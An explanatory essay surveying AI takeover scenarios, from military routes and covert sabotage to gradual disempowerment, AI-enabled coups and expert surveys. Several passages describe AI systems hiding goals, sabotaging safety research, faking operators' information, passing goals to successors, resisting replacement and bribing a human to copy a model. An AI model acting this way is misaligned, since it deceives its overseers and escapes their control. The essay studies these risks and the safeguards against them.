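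An AI also would not need all three routes. One that could not build an army might still frighten a government, and it might combine a modest robot force with human allies and threats. Steckler has to show that all of these combinations are unlikely, because each story needs to describe only one that works.

But all the routes require people not to notice, or not to act, while an AI gathers what it needs. If the developer caught its system early, none of them would work. The total risk therefore depends less on the number of military obstacles than on how well people can monitor AI before it reaches those obstacles.

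Steckler argues that replacing the military's equipment would take so long that the world would become much more alert to the danger. An AI might wait. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Greenblatt, suggested that waiting would improve its chances, because AI would come to control more of the economy. But he also pointed out that the AI might expect its developer to replace it with a model that had different goals, which would give it a reason to act early. Greenblatt added that people might get better at controlling AI, or the AI might be impatient.

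Slow institutions such as armies have some protection because AI companies replace their models every few months, while military equipment takes decades to replace. A misaligned model could wait for a robot army only if its successors shared its goals or it kept running somewhere in secret. The military part of the story therefore depends on the part set inside the AI company, where nobody has yet seen a model pass its goals on to a successor. Greenblatt hopes to use the prospect of replacement to make AI systems choose between acting early, when people can catch them, and doing useful safety work.

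### Winning without a battle

Greenblatt thinks the most plausible takeover involves fighting only very late, if at all. He calls it the "humans give the AIs everything they need" story. The AI systems sabotage research that might expose them, but otherwise do excellent work. They cure diseases and help industry grow, and people conclude that AI has gone well. People might never find out about the takeover, because the systems act openly only if people get in their way, and by then they run the armies and most of the economy.

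*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this kind of takeover to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear site while giving the technicians false information. In the essay, people have lost control once the information on their screens is false, and any violence comes later. Steckler's figures about troops and bases are a weaker objection to this story, because the troops would have no reason to fight.

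An AI's mistake can already bring armed forces close to fighting. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme to Iran. American planes were apparently in the air, preparing to attack, before human intelligence found the mistake. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary disasters to focus on this incident.

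The incident shows a gap in the argument from offline equipment. A helicopter with no internet connection still flies where its commander sends it, and the commander may rely on a networked computer. An AI could influence how people use weapons it could never hack. But in this case the AI had no plan, and people with another source of information caught the error. To direct an army for years, an AI would have to deceive many people who could compare its reports with what they saw.

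Steckler regards poorly controlled AI in the military as a serious and immediate danger. He thinks officials are likely to dismiss dramatic takeover stories, and that safety advocates should focus on present risks instead, since many of the same measures would also help against a takeover.

Cotra is more concerned about dependence on a single supplier. If one company's AI became far better than all others, she writes, governments might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Keeping several companies at a similar level would reduce that dependence, but a closer race would leave each of them less time to work on safety. She is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside body checking compliance. Those rules would work better against an ambitious chief executive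 than against a misaligned AI. If a model were hiding its goals, requiring its developer to sell it could put it inside more governments and armies.

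## How could people lose control without any AI seizing it?

People might lose control by replacing themselves with AI one job at a time, even if no AI system ever hid a goal from its developer. This is called gradual disempowerment, and it could happen in the economy, the state and culture at once. It resembles Christiano's story of systems that pursue whatever people can measure, but here the systems don't have to mislead anyone. Each may do roughly what its owner asked, and the harm comes from competition among companies, governments and individuals.

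### The Production Web

In Andrew Critch's "Production Web" story, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. Critch published it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), two years before the version he wrote with Russell.

Critch tells three versions of the story. They differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether companies abandon slow human banks for digital currencies or some banks automate to keep up. People die out in every version, because companies that automate more outcompete those that automate less. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough,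 and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

The usual restraints on companies fail along the way. Auditors learn little from transactions that leave no paper trail. American antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, but these companies sell good products very cheaply. Countries with lax rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the machines are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

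Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and still find it very hard to regulate. Food testing is their more hopeful precedent. Diners can't detect the small amounts of lead that slowly damage mental health, so American regulators test food on everyone's behalf. When Critch and Russell wrote in 2023, the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

The Production Web depends on misalignment more than it first appears to. The companies seem to maximise production, but their true objectives are left over from early business training, in networks of numbers that nobody can read. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but it would have no reason to use up the air they breathe. The ending therefore requires either AI that serves its owners badly or owners who can't agree to stop. One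 reader of Critch's post also doubts that competition works so efficiently, since large companies can survive for a long time without the best methods and customers may turn against automation. Slower competition would give governments more time, but it would not remove the competitive pressure.

### The Flash Economy

Critch also wrote a faster version, the Flash Economy, which takes about two years. A company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to create self-running organisations that arrange deals between companies and take a share of the profits. There are dozens after 60 days, and by day 150 they do business with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that publish true but carefully chosen information.

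One of these organisations hires about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses. House prices fall, so it gives homeowners cars and yachts to stop them calling for regulation. Most people think humanity has "won the lottery". In the second year, three organisations start building factories that each produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none ran out of materials. The organisations divide the Earth between them and eventually use up what people need to live.

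This version is a weaker example of losing control without a seizure. Before the factories spread, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, which is coercion. The organisations also have to become expert manipulators within three months. The slower Production Web requires neither coercion nor such rapid mastery of manipulation, only that companies keep making the cheaper choice.

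### Why do institutions serve people at all?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account. It applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, meaning how far an economy, a state or a culture gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But institutions also depend on people's labour, thinking and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. It is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

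In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' share of income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because others pay for their work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they are paid too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. AI could do those other tasks too. Money would then stop going mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. People might get little warning of this from their pay. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

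States depend on people in a similar way. Even a dictator needs officials, taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Automated police and armies would weaken that incentive, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

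The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create, select and pass on ideas, an ideology could survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it only partly illustrates a culture that could continue without people.

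Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say over its direction. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs even as the economy grows. AI companies could outbid them for land and energy, which would make food expensive even if entertainment were almost free.

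### A state that lives on AI revenue

The simplest version of the story is about jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. A government could break this chain by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could solve that problem but create another.

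Suppose a country raises $500 billion a year, with $400 billion from taxes on people's wages and purchases and $100 billion from companies. If a tenth of the people stop working or leave, the government loses about $40 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

Twenty years later, AI does nearly all the work. The government raises $1,000 billion, of which $950 billion comes from AI companies. The other $50 billion comes from people, who pay most of it out of an income the government gives them. The government would lose 0.5 per cent of its revenue if a tenth of the people refused to cooperate, but 9.5 per cent if a tenth of the AI companies' business moved abroad.

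Voters then ask for limits on data centres, which are pushing up the price of land and electricity. The companies threaten to leave, and the finance ministry takes their side. A strike would achieve nothing because few people have jobs. The companies can pay for lobbying and for AI-written news opposing the limits. Elections continue and no AI system has disobeyed anyone, but the government can now cut its critics' payments, and they have no comparable way to punish the government.

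Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. When the state protects people from the economy, everything depends on the state just as it loses its reasons to serve them. Other remedies have the same weakness. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power helps less if AI-made culture has changed what they want. Institutions can influence each other for worse as well as for better. For decades, tobacco companies used money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

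Real countries already provide some evidence. Political scientists call countries "rentier states" if they live on income such as oil money rather than taxes on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues say such governments tend to be less responsive. But Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, though it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that strong institutions could last for some time after a country's revenue changed. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work in its offices, hospitals and army, so its example tests only part of the argument.

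### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline, from *accumulative* risk. In the second kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Each disruption may look manageable on its own, much as no single greenhouse gas emission changes the climate.

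Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information blame one another, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

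A single superintelligence can cause a decisive catastrophe by spreading its influence through every part of society. In the 2040 story, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few parts, and the damage combines. People may partly recover several times during the decline.

Gradual disempowerment and accumulative catastrophe are both slow, but they can look very different to someone living through them. In the accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, the world becomes visibly more fragile and then breaks down, so people would probably know they were in trouble. In the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, society might never break down. It might have low crime, efficient public services and rapid growth, and people might have to be persuaded that they were in trouble.

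One objection to Kasirzadeh is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but weak evidence that people couldn't recover from one. Her distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is more persuasive as a guide to prevention. International monitoring of the most advanced AI might prevent a decisive catastrophe. Noticing an accumulative one would require regulators in many sectors to share what they see, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

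### Would loyal AI warn people?

AI systems that really served people could presumably warn them that they were losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, makes this objection in most detail. It asks how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could lose power if each had a truthful, superintelligent adviser. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. The essay's writer thinks ordinary people could well lose their influence, but to a small human elite. The writer also thinks extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than a future in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment.

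Critch's estimate is far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. Neither figure comes from a model that others could check, so they mainly show how much two people who take the idea seriously can disagree.

Kulveit answers the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* by asking whom the AI would be loyal to. He argues that most people won't have a superintelligence they trained themselves. Companies and governments will build the most capable systems, after weaker AI has already changed their incentives. In a reply to the critic, he adds that if a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends, and if it is loyal to the president, the country is on its way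 to a dictatorship.

The critic also tried to make the best case for the other side. In that argument, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer flattery to bad news, so truthful AI loses sales. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the belief that machines deserve to inherit the future. Countries would like to agree on limits but can't trust each other's AI systems. To check a rival's system, a country would have to let its own AI inspect the rival's training data and code, and the rival would refuse because nobody has checked the inspecting AI either.

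The critic found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. AI has to be accurate on questions that people can check, and that accuracy might carry over to questions they can't. Companies could keep truthful models for their own use. And if alignment were only slightly wrong, millions of AI researchers would have years to improve it.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. Nobody would let a ten-year-old run a country, and well-aligned AI might be as far ahead of adults as adults are of children. If AI made better decisions by people's own standards, people might have more effective control over their lives than now. But children grow up and take over, and people who had given up every decision might be unable to correct the AI if it turned out to be less well aligned than they thought.

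### Would owners keep control?

Machines don't earn wages by default, so if AI does all the work, the critic argues, the income should go to the people who own the AI and other property. Governments could make the rest of the population owners too by using AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. That income wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year.

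Kulveit replies that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights, so relying on ownership makes the state even more important. Ownership also protects people less when the economy is changing rapidly. England's landed aristocracy, for example, was in a strong position before the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

He also points out that the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. One commenter objects that kings did not lose power so quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and after the French Revolution British monarchs had good reason to give up the powers they had left. To the commenter, this looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere. The commenter thinks ideas also mattered, though less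 than the threat of revolution, because some aristocrats read writers who favoured popular government and were sincerely persuaded. On either account, a king's legal title was not enough to preserve his power.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, proposes corporations that AI systems would run and humans would own, and discusses the objection that these would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that owners would have no natural reason to let a company's money serve an AI's private aims, and that governments could direct help to people who lose their jobs. For other kinds of disempowerment, it proposes political remedies. This response is reasonable as law, but it relies on the political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

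### Is it a takeover or a bad society?

If a few hundred executives and officials ended up with all the power, that would be an oligarchy, not an AI takeover. Many people would find it just as bad, but it would need different remedies because the people in charge could still change course. The critic thinks most versions of gradual disempowerment would end in oligarchy.

Widespread automation isn't enough for a takeover either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures people's influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but counts a low score as an existential catastrophe only if people have also permanently lost any realistic way to restore their influence. Voters in the country that lives on AI revenue would have a bad government, but they could still restore their influence if they were able to elect a new one, tax the companies and close some data centres. If the new government couldn't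 run hospitals or the electricity grid without the companies' consent, the loss would be much closer to permanent.

The hardest cases are those where no AI system has a goal of its own. A tax system might use obedient AI to pursue revenue, an army to pursue security, and a thousand companies to pursue profit, with results that no person wants. Whether that is an AI takeover depends on whether an institution's aims count as the goals of the machines that carry them out, but it matters more whether anyone can still stop the process.

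### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing societies in which each change strengthens the next and the slide towards disaster meets almost no opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could, and the resulting conflict might stop the process or send it in a direction nobody predicted.

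Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect competition to defeat it. A company or country that keeps people in charge falls behind those that don't, and later the police can stop protests before they spread. Until then, workers can still strike and soldiers can still disobey, so much depends on whether people object while their labour still matters.

The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provoked demands for regulation, which supports Jedlička's argument. But those incidents involved agents breaking into other companies' systems. Gradual disempowerment consists mostly of changes like a cheaper AI accountant or a more patient AI tutor, which are much harder to object to than a break-in.

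### A danger with no villain

The main advantage of this story for newcomers is that it doesn't require a machine that wants power. Someone who thinks scheming AI is science fiction can still ask what would happen to their vote if the government no longer needed their work. The story also explains why making every AI system obedient might not be enough, since obedient systems can serve institutions that have stopped serving people. It also shows how people could lose control while most of their lives were improving.

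Loss of control without a takeover is harder to picture than a story with a villain. Kulveit finds that even experts often turn it into a more familiar scenario, such as Christiano's influence-seeking systems, or respond to only one part of the problem at a time. They say the state will redistribute money, then that culture will protect democracy, then that the economy will support culture. Each answer is sensible, but all three institutions may be losing their need for people at the same time.

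The story includes little about how strong the pressure to replace people would be compared with leaders' wish to stay in power, or about when the loss of control would become irreversible. It is also a poor guide to a fast takeoff, and Kulveit accepts that it matters most if no sudden loss of control comes first.

Researchers have begun to look for early signs of this loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use AI models in practice and looks for "situational disempowerment", for example when someone comes to see the world in a badly distorted way or acts against their own values. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their human members no longer act on their own values, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to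 be doing it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements for whole societies, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. None of these alone would show whether people had lost control, because people can delegate a decision and still be able to take it back. A company or ministry could test this more directly by switching its AI off for a week and seeing what its staff could still do.

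## In what respects do the takeover stories differ?

The differences between takeover stories matter because a test that is useful for one story can be useless for another. If a company switched its AI off for a week, it would learn whether its staff could still do their jobs, but not whether the AI had a hidden goal.

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted takeover stories by three main variables: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. The table below applies their scheme to three newer stories as well (Sable, *AI 2027* and gradual disempowerment). It also adds columns for how much each story relies on competition, the point after which people can't regain control, and whether AI seizes power or people hand it over.

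| Story | Speed | One system or many | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Moment of no return | How AI gets power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence (Bostrom) | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | Matters little | The intelligence explosion | Seizes it |
| Sable | Gradual, then sudden at the end | One, in many copies | Inner | Moderate | Probably during the pandemic | Seizes some, then people hand over more |
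| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Fast, without a single jump | One, later allied with a Chinese system | Outer and inner | Strong | Soon after the committee keeps Agent-4 | People hand over most, then it seizes the rest |
| Flash Economy (Critch) | Sudden | Many | Outer | Strong | The second year, when people can no longer fight the factories | Both |
| Measurable goals (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Strong | No single moment | People hand it over |
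| Influence-seekers (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Inner | Strong | A crisis in which many systems fail | People hand over some, then it seizes the rest |
| Faked reports (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Strong | When the systems can control what people see | People hand over some, then it seizes the rest |
| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Very strong | When people can no longer stop the companies | People hand it over |
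| One winner after a slow takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | Strong | When one system's lead becomes decisive | Seizes it |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Gradual | Many | None needed in the AI itself | Very strong | Unclear | People hand it over |

### The hard placements

*AI 2027* is hard to classify as a fast or slow takeover. Each of OpenBrain's models builds on the one before, and no single discovery changes everything. But the company goes from clumsy agents to a system better than any human researcher in about two years, and the rest of the world has barely adjusted by the time Agent-4 arrives. For the people who have to respond, the pace is much closer to Bostrom's story than to Christiano's, in which AI has run factories and police forces for years.

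The misalignment in *AI 2027* involves both outer and inner failures. Training rewards results that look good, which is an outer failure. The inner failure is that Agent-4 comes to care about AI progress for its own sake, which nobody asked for. A better way of scoring its work would have fixed only part of the problem.

The table's count of systems also depends on an assumption about how copies would behave. It treats all the copies of Sable or Agent-4 as one system because they share a goal. Agents trained by the same company do not always act together. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents left the message board because they thought the hacking was wrong, while others carried on. If copies of Agent-4 disagreed like that, OpenBrain might find one willing to inform on the rest.

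The Sable story has two reasonable candidates for the moment of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares place it very early, when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs. People could still have switched Sable off then, and for some time afterwards, if they had known what it was doing. The table uses the later date, when people depend on Sable's medical research and could not remove it even if they found out. The earlier date is more useful to a company deciding when to stop, and the later one to a government trying to work out whether stopping is still possible.

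Clarke and Martin gave two different answers about how strong competitive pressure is in the story of the faked reports. In one analysis they reasoned that it must be stronger than in Christiano's story about measurable goals, since people see more accidents and still don't stop. In another they reasoned that it must be weaker, because people put so much effort into repairs. Both inferences are sound, because competition in the story of the faked reports is strong enough to prevent a halt but weak enough to leave time and money for repairs, which a single word in a table can't convey.

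Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the misalignment column, because every AI system in it could be doing what its owner wants. Someone who treated an institution's aims as the goals of its machines could enter "outer" in that column. The story would then match Christiano's story about measurable goals on all three of Clarke and Martin's variables, even though AI advisers mislead people in Christiano's story and need not do so in gradual disempowerment.

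### What a reader has to believe

Stories in which AI seizes power assume that it is very capable, because an AI that starts with nothing has to outwit or overpower everyone else. An AI that already runs the factories and the power grid can succeed with much less ability, because it only has to keep what people have given it. But stories in which people hand over power assume that companies and governments would keep doing so for years despite the warning signs.

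A reader who doubts that software could ever beat an army has a good reason to doubt Bostrom's story and a weaker one to doubt the Production Web. Someone who expects governments to act firmly after the first serious accidents has more reason to doubt the Production Web than Bostrom's story.

Clarke and Martin also suggest looking at how many important decisions have to go wrong. A story is less plausible if it needs several groups to make bad choices, and more plausible if it ends the same way whatever they choose. In Bostrom's story, one developer's mistake may be enough. The Production Web needs thousands of companies to choose automation, but their choices aren't independent because they all face the same competitors, so the number of companies is a poor guide to how likely the story is.

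The table covers only stories that somebody has written. Clarke and Martin came up with others by varying one or more features of these stories. In one, AI progresses slowly and many systems are about equally capable, but one of them finds a single trick that works on everyone, such as an exceptionally good way to manipulate people. In another, governments give control of their armies to AI systems that represent them faithfully. The systems are bad at predicting one another and at judging whether they would win, so they start arms races and then fight destructive wars they had already committed to. That would be a catastrophe, but not really a takeover if every system was still pursuing its own government's goals.

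### Who intends the harm?

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: people using AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Critch and Tsimerman make finer distinctions, but only among futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They sort these futures by who meant to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI.

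Each answer has its own short story. In the one where nobody means to kill, robots win legal rights, then most of the jobs, then elected office. Machines become the main customers in the economy, solar panels replace crops because they pay better, and most of the remaining people starve. In the story about individuals, groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in realistic simulations until they have removed every weak point. The AI story begins with a program that runs a social media service and realises that people might switch it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company. The employee, tempted and frightened, copies a much more capable AI for the program.

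Critch and Tsimerman count a death as intended even if the killer meant to kill only some people and the violence spread, much as the law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders. When a case fits more than one category, they put it in the earliest one on their list, which starts with states and ends with AI. This rule keeps each case in a single category but can hide an AI's part in events. If an AI planned a nuclear war and started it by forging a radar warning, and the war killed nearly everyone, the case would still belong under states because the two governments that fought it meant to kill.

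A single story can also allow for either intended or unintended deaths. Sable kills people either on purpose or as a side effect of using up the planet, but people could have done the same things to prevent the deaths in both versions. Clearer examples are the Production Web, where nobody intends the harm, and the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, where an AI does. Gradual disempowerment and Christiano's story about measurable goals may not involve any deaths, so they can fall outside this classification.

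Whether anyone intends the harm matters most when people decide how to prevent it. A government can threaten a general or a terrorist with prison, and it can fine a company. Threats do much less when the damage comes from thousands of ordinary business decisions. Whether a threat would work on an AI depends on the AI's goals and on whether anyone can still carry out the threat.

### Coups by people who control AI

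Asking who intends the harm also helps to classify coups, which are easy to confuse with AI takeovers. In a coup, people seize power illegally, and they might use AI to do it. Most coups would fall outside Critch and Tsimerman's scheme as they wrote it, because a coup need not kill many people, but it is still clear who intends the harm. A president who uses automated police to cancel an election acts through the state, and executives who turn their company's AI on the government act through an institution. A few officers or engineers with secret access to a powerful model would count as individuals, at least until they won and became the state.

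Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) why AI could make it much easier for somebody to seize power. Today that person needs the help of many others, any of whom may refuse, warn the public or change sides. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would make that help unnecessary.

A takeover could happen in plain sight if a head of state replaces people in the army and the civil service with AI systems and insists that the systems follow the leader's orders above all else. Each replacement may look like an ordinary cost saving. By the time the leader gives an unlawful order, nobody is left in the chain of command to refuse it.

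Secret loyalty would be harder to notice. An executive at an AI company might have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to serve the executive when it matters. If the company used that model to help build later ones, the model could pass its loyalty on to them, and the company might then sell these later models to the armed forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access, where a handful of people at the leading company or in a government project could keep the best AI to themselves. With huge numbers of copies planning, hacking and designing weapons for them, they might overcome opponents who had only older systems.

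The secret loyalty closely resembles what Agent-4 attempts in *AI 2027*, except that the beneficiary is a person. The similarity is useful because inspectors looking for hidden goals in a model could find either kind. The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* comes close to the third possibility. If the committee that commands OpenBrain's obedient superintelligence held its power lawfully, citizens would have as little chance of removing the committee as they would after a coup.

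A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt one would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power, and they could not easily have other people monitor it as it did so. The commenter adds that if the AI handed the power straight back to the plotters, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

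### How likely did researchers think each story was?

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely, supposing that one had happened. Most surveys about AI catastrophes are about how likely one is. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) describes the results, based on 75 replies.

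In Clarke and Martin's breakdown, the researchers on average gave a single superintelligence 16 per cent, Christiano's story about measurable goals 18 per cent and his story about influence-seekers 16 per cent. War and misuse together received 26 per cent, and other causes 25 per cent. The figure for war and misuse doesn't agree with the summary published by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, which puts the average for each of the five named scenarios between 15 and 18 per cent. War and misuse should then have at least 30 per cent together. That would bring the total to about 105 per cent, so perhaps some people's answers didn't add up to 100. Whichever figure is right, misaligned AI taking control accounted for only about half of the total.

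The researchers disagreed strongly about how likely each scenario was, even though the averages were similar across scenarios. For every scenario, at least one researcher put the chance at 70 per cent or more, and 77 per cent of the researchers gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. They also reported low confidence, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Of those who replied, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett warn that this does not necessarily mean respondents had come to find a fast takeoff less plausible, because they may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. Many of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

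The survey records opinions from before ChatGPT, *AI 2027* and the paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". Those opinions may have changed a great deal since then, and newer surveys mostly use different questions. The survey's definition of a catastrophe also included a future in which humanity survives but uses AI badly and falls far short of what it could have achieved.

### What newer surveys ask

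*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) asked people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk for the overall probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent. For particular kinds of risk, the survey asked only about priorities. Of 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on takeovers by humans using AI. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, but this result came almost entirely from those who expected it to take until after 2032 for AI to be able to do more than 90 per cent of today's jobs. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

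These people may have prioritised human coups because they thought too few researchers were working on them, not necessarily because they thought such coups more likely. One critic adds that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that argued for this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that other memos had become popular through the attendees' own votes.

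Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey of a larger panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from military systems. They less often expected it to come from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Events of this size would be warning shots at most, so the answers are better evidence of what people might see first than of how a takeover would end.

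Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the same panel saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen through a coup or through an elected government slowly silencing its critics. Some of the forecasters pointed to better tools for surveillance and repression. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a late 2025 study of 272 experts, who thought that concentration of power had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm even if organisations and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

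The forecasting panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 10 per cent by 2100 if progress is rapid. This figure includes a pandemic that a terrorist designs with AI, but excludes a takeover that kills no one. Individual estimates can also combine different risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. His figure combines the failure of a model with harm that people, organisations or countries cause by using one.

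Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to choose the likeliest main cause if AI led to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The models chose loss of control over AI far more intelligent than people in 88 per cent of their answers, competition in 10 per cent, organisational failure in 1 per cent and malicious use almost never. These four choices don't match the kinds of takeover story exactly, because handing control to AI under competitive pressure counted as competition. Kauk thinks the models' answers about the risk probably reflect what people have written and how companies have trained the models. They are therefore poor evidence about the future, but a newcomer who asks a chatbot how AI might take over will probably hear a story about rogue AI.

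### Early evidence and safeguards

The differences are easiest to see by comparing *AI 2027* with gradual disempowerment. Early evidence for *AI 2027* would come from inside an AI company. Staff might discover that a model had tampered with the training of its successor, that it was deliberately doing poor safety research, or that copies of it were running without permission. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that their models had acted on their own. These disclosures make the early part of the story more believable, but they are much weaker evidence for the later part, in which a model passes its goals on.

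A company worried about this story coming true would keep any model it suspected from designing the next one. It could train the successor with help from an older model it trusted more, keep the models' reasoning in readable language, and give someone outside the project the authority to stop the work.

None of this would do much about gradual disempowerment, in which inspectors could read every thought of every AI system and find nothing wrong. An early sign might be a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies and very little from people's work. Others might be officials who approve whatever the software recommends because nobody on the staff can check it, or a party that wins an election by promising to limit AI and then finds that it can't. Suitable safeguards would include keeping enough trained people to run essential services without AI, and giving citizens rights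 and income that don't depend on whether the economy needs them. Those safeguards would not have stopped Agent-4, because it takes control of OpenBrain while most people still have jobs.

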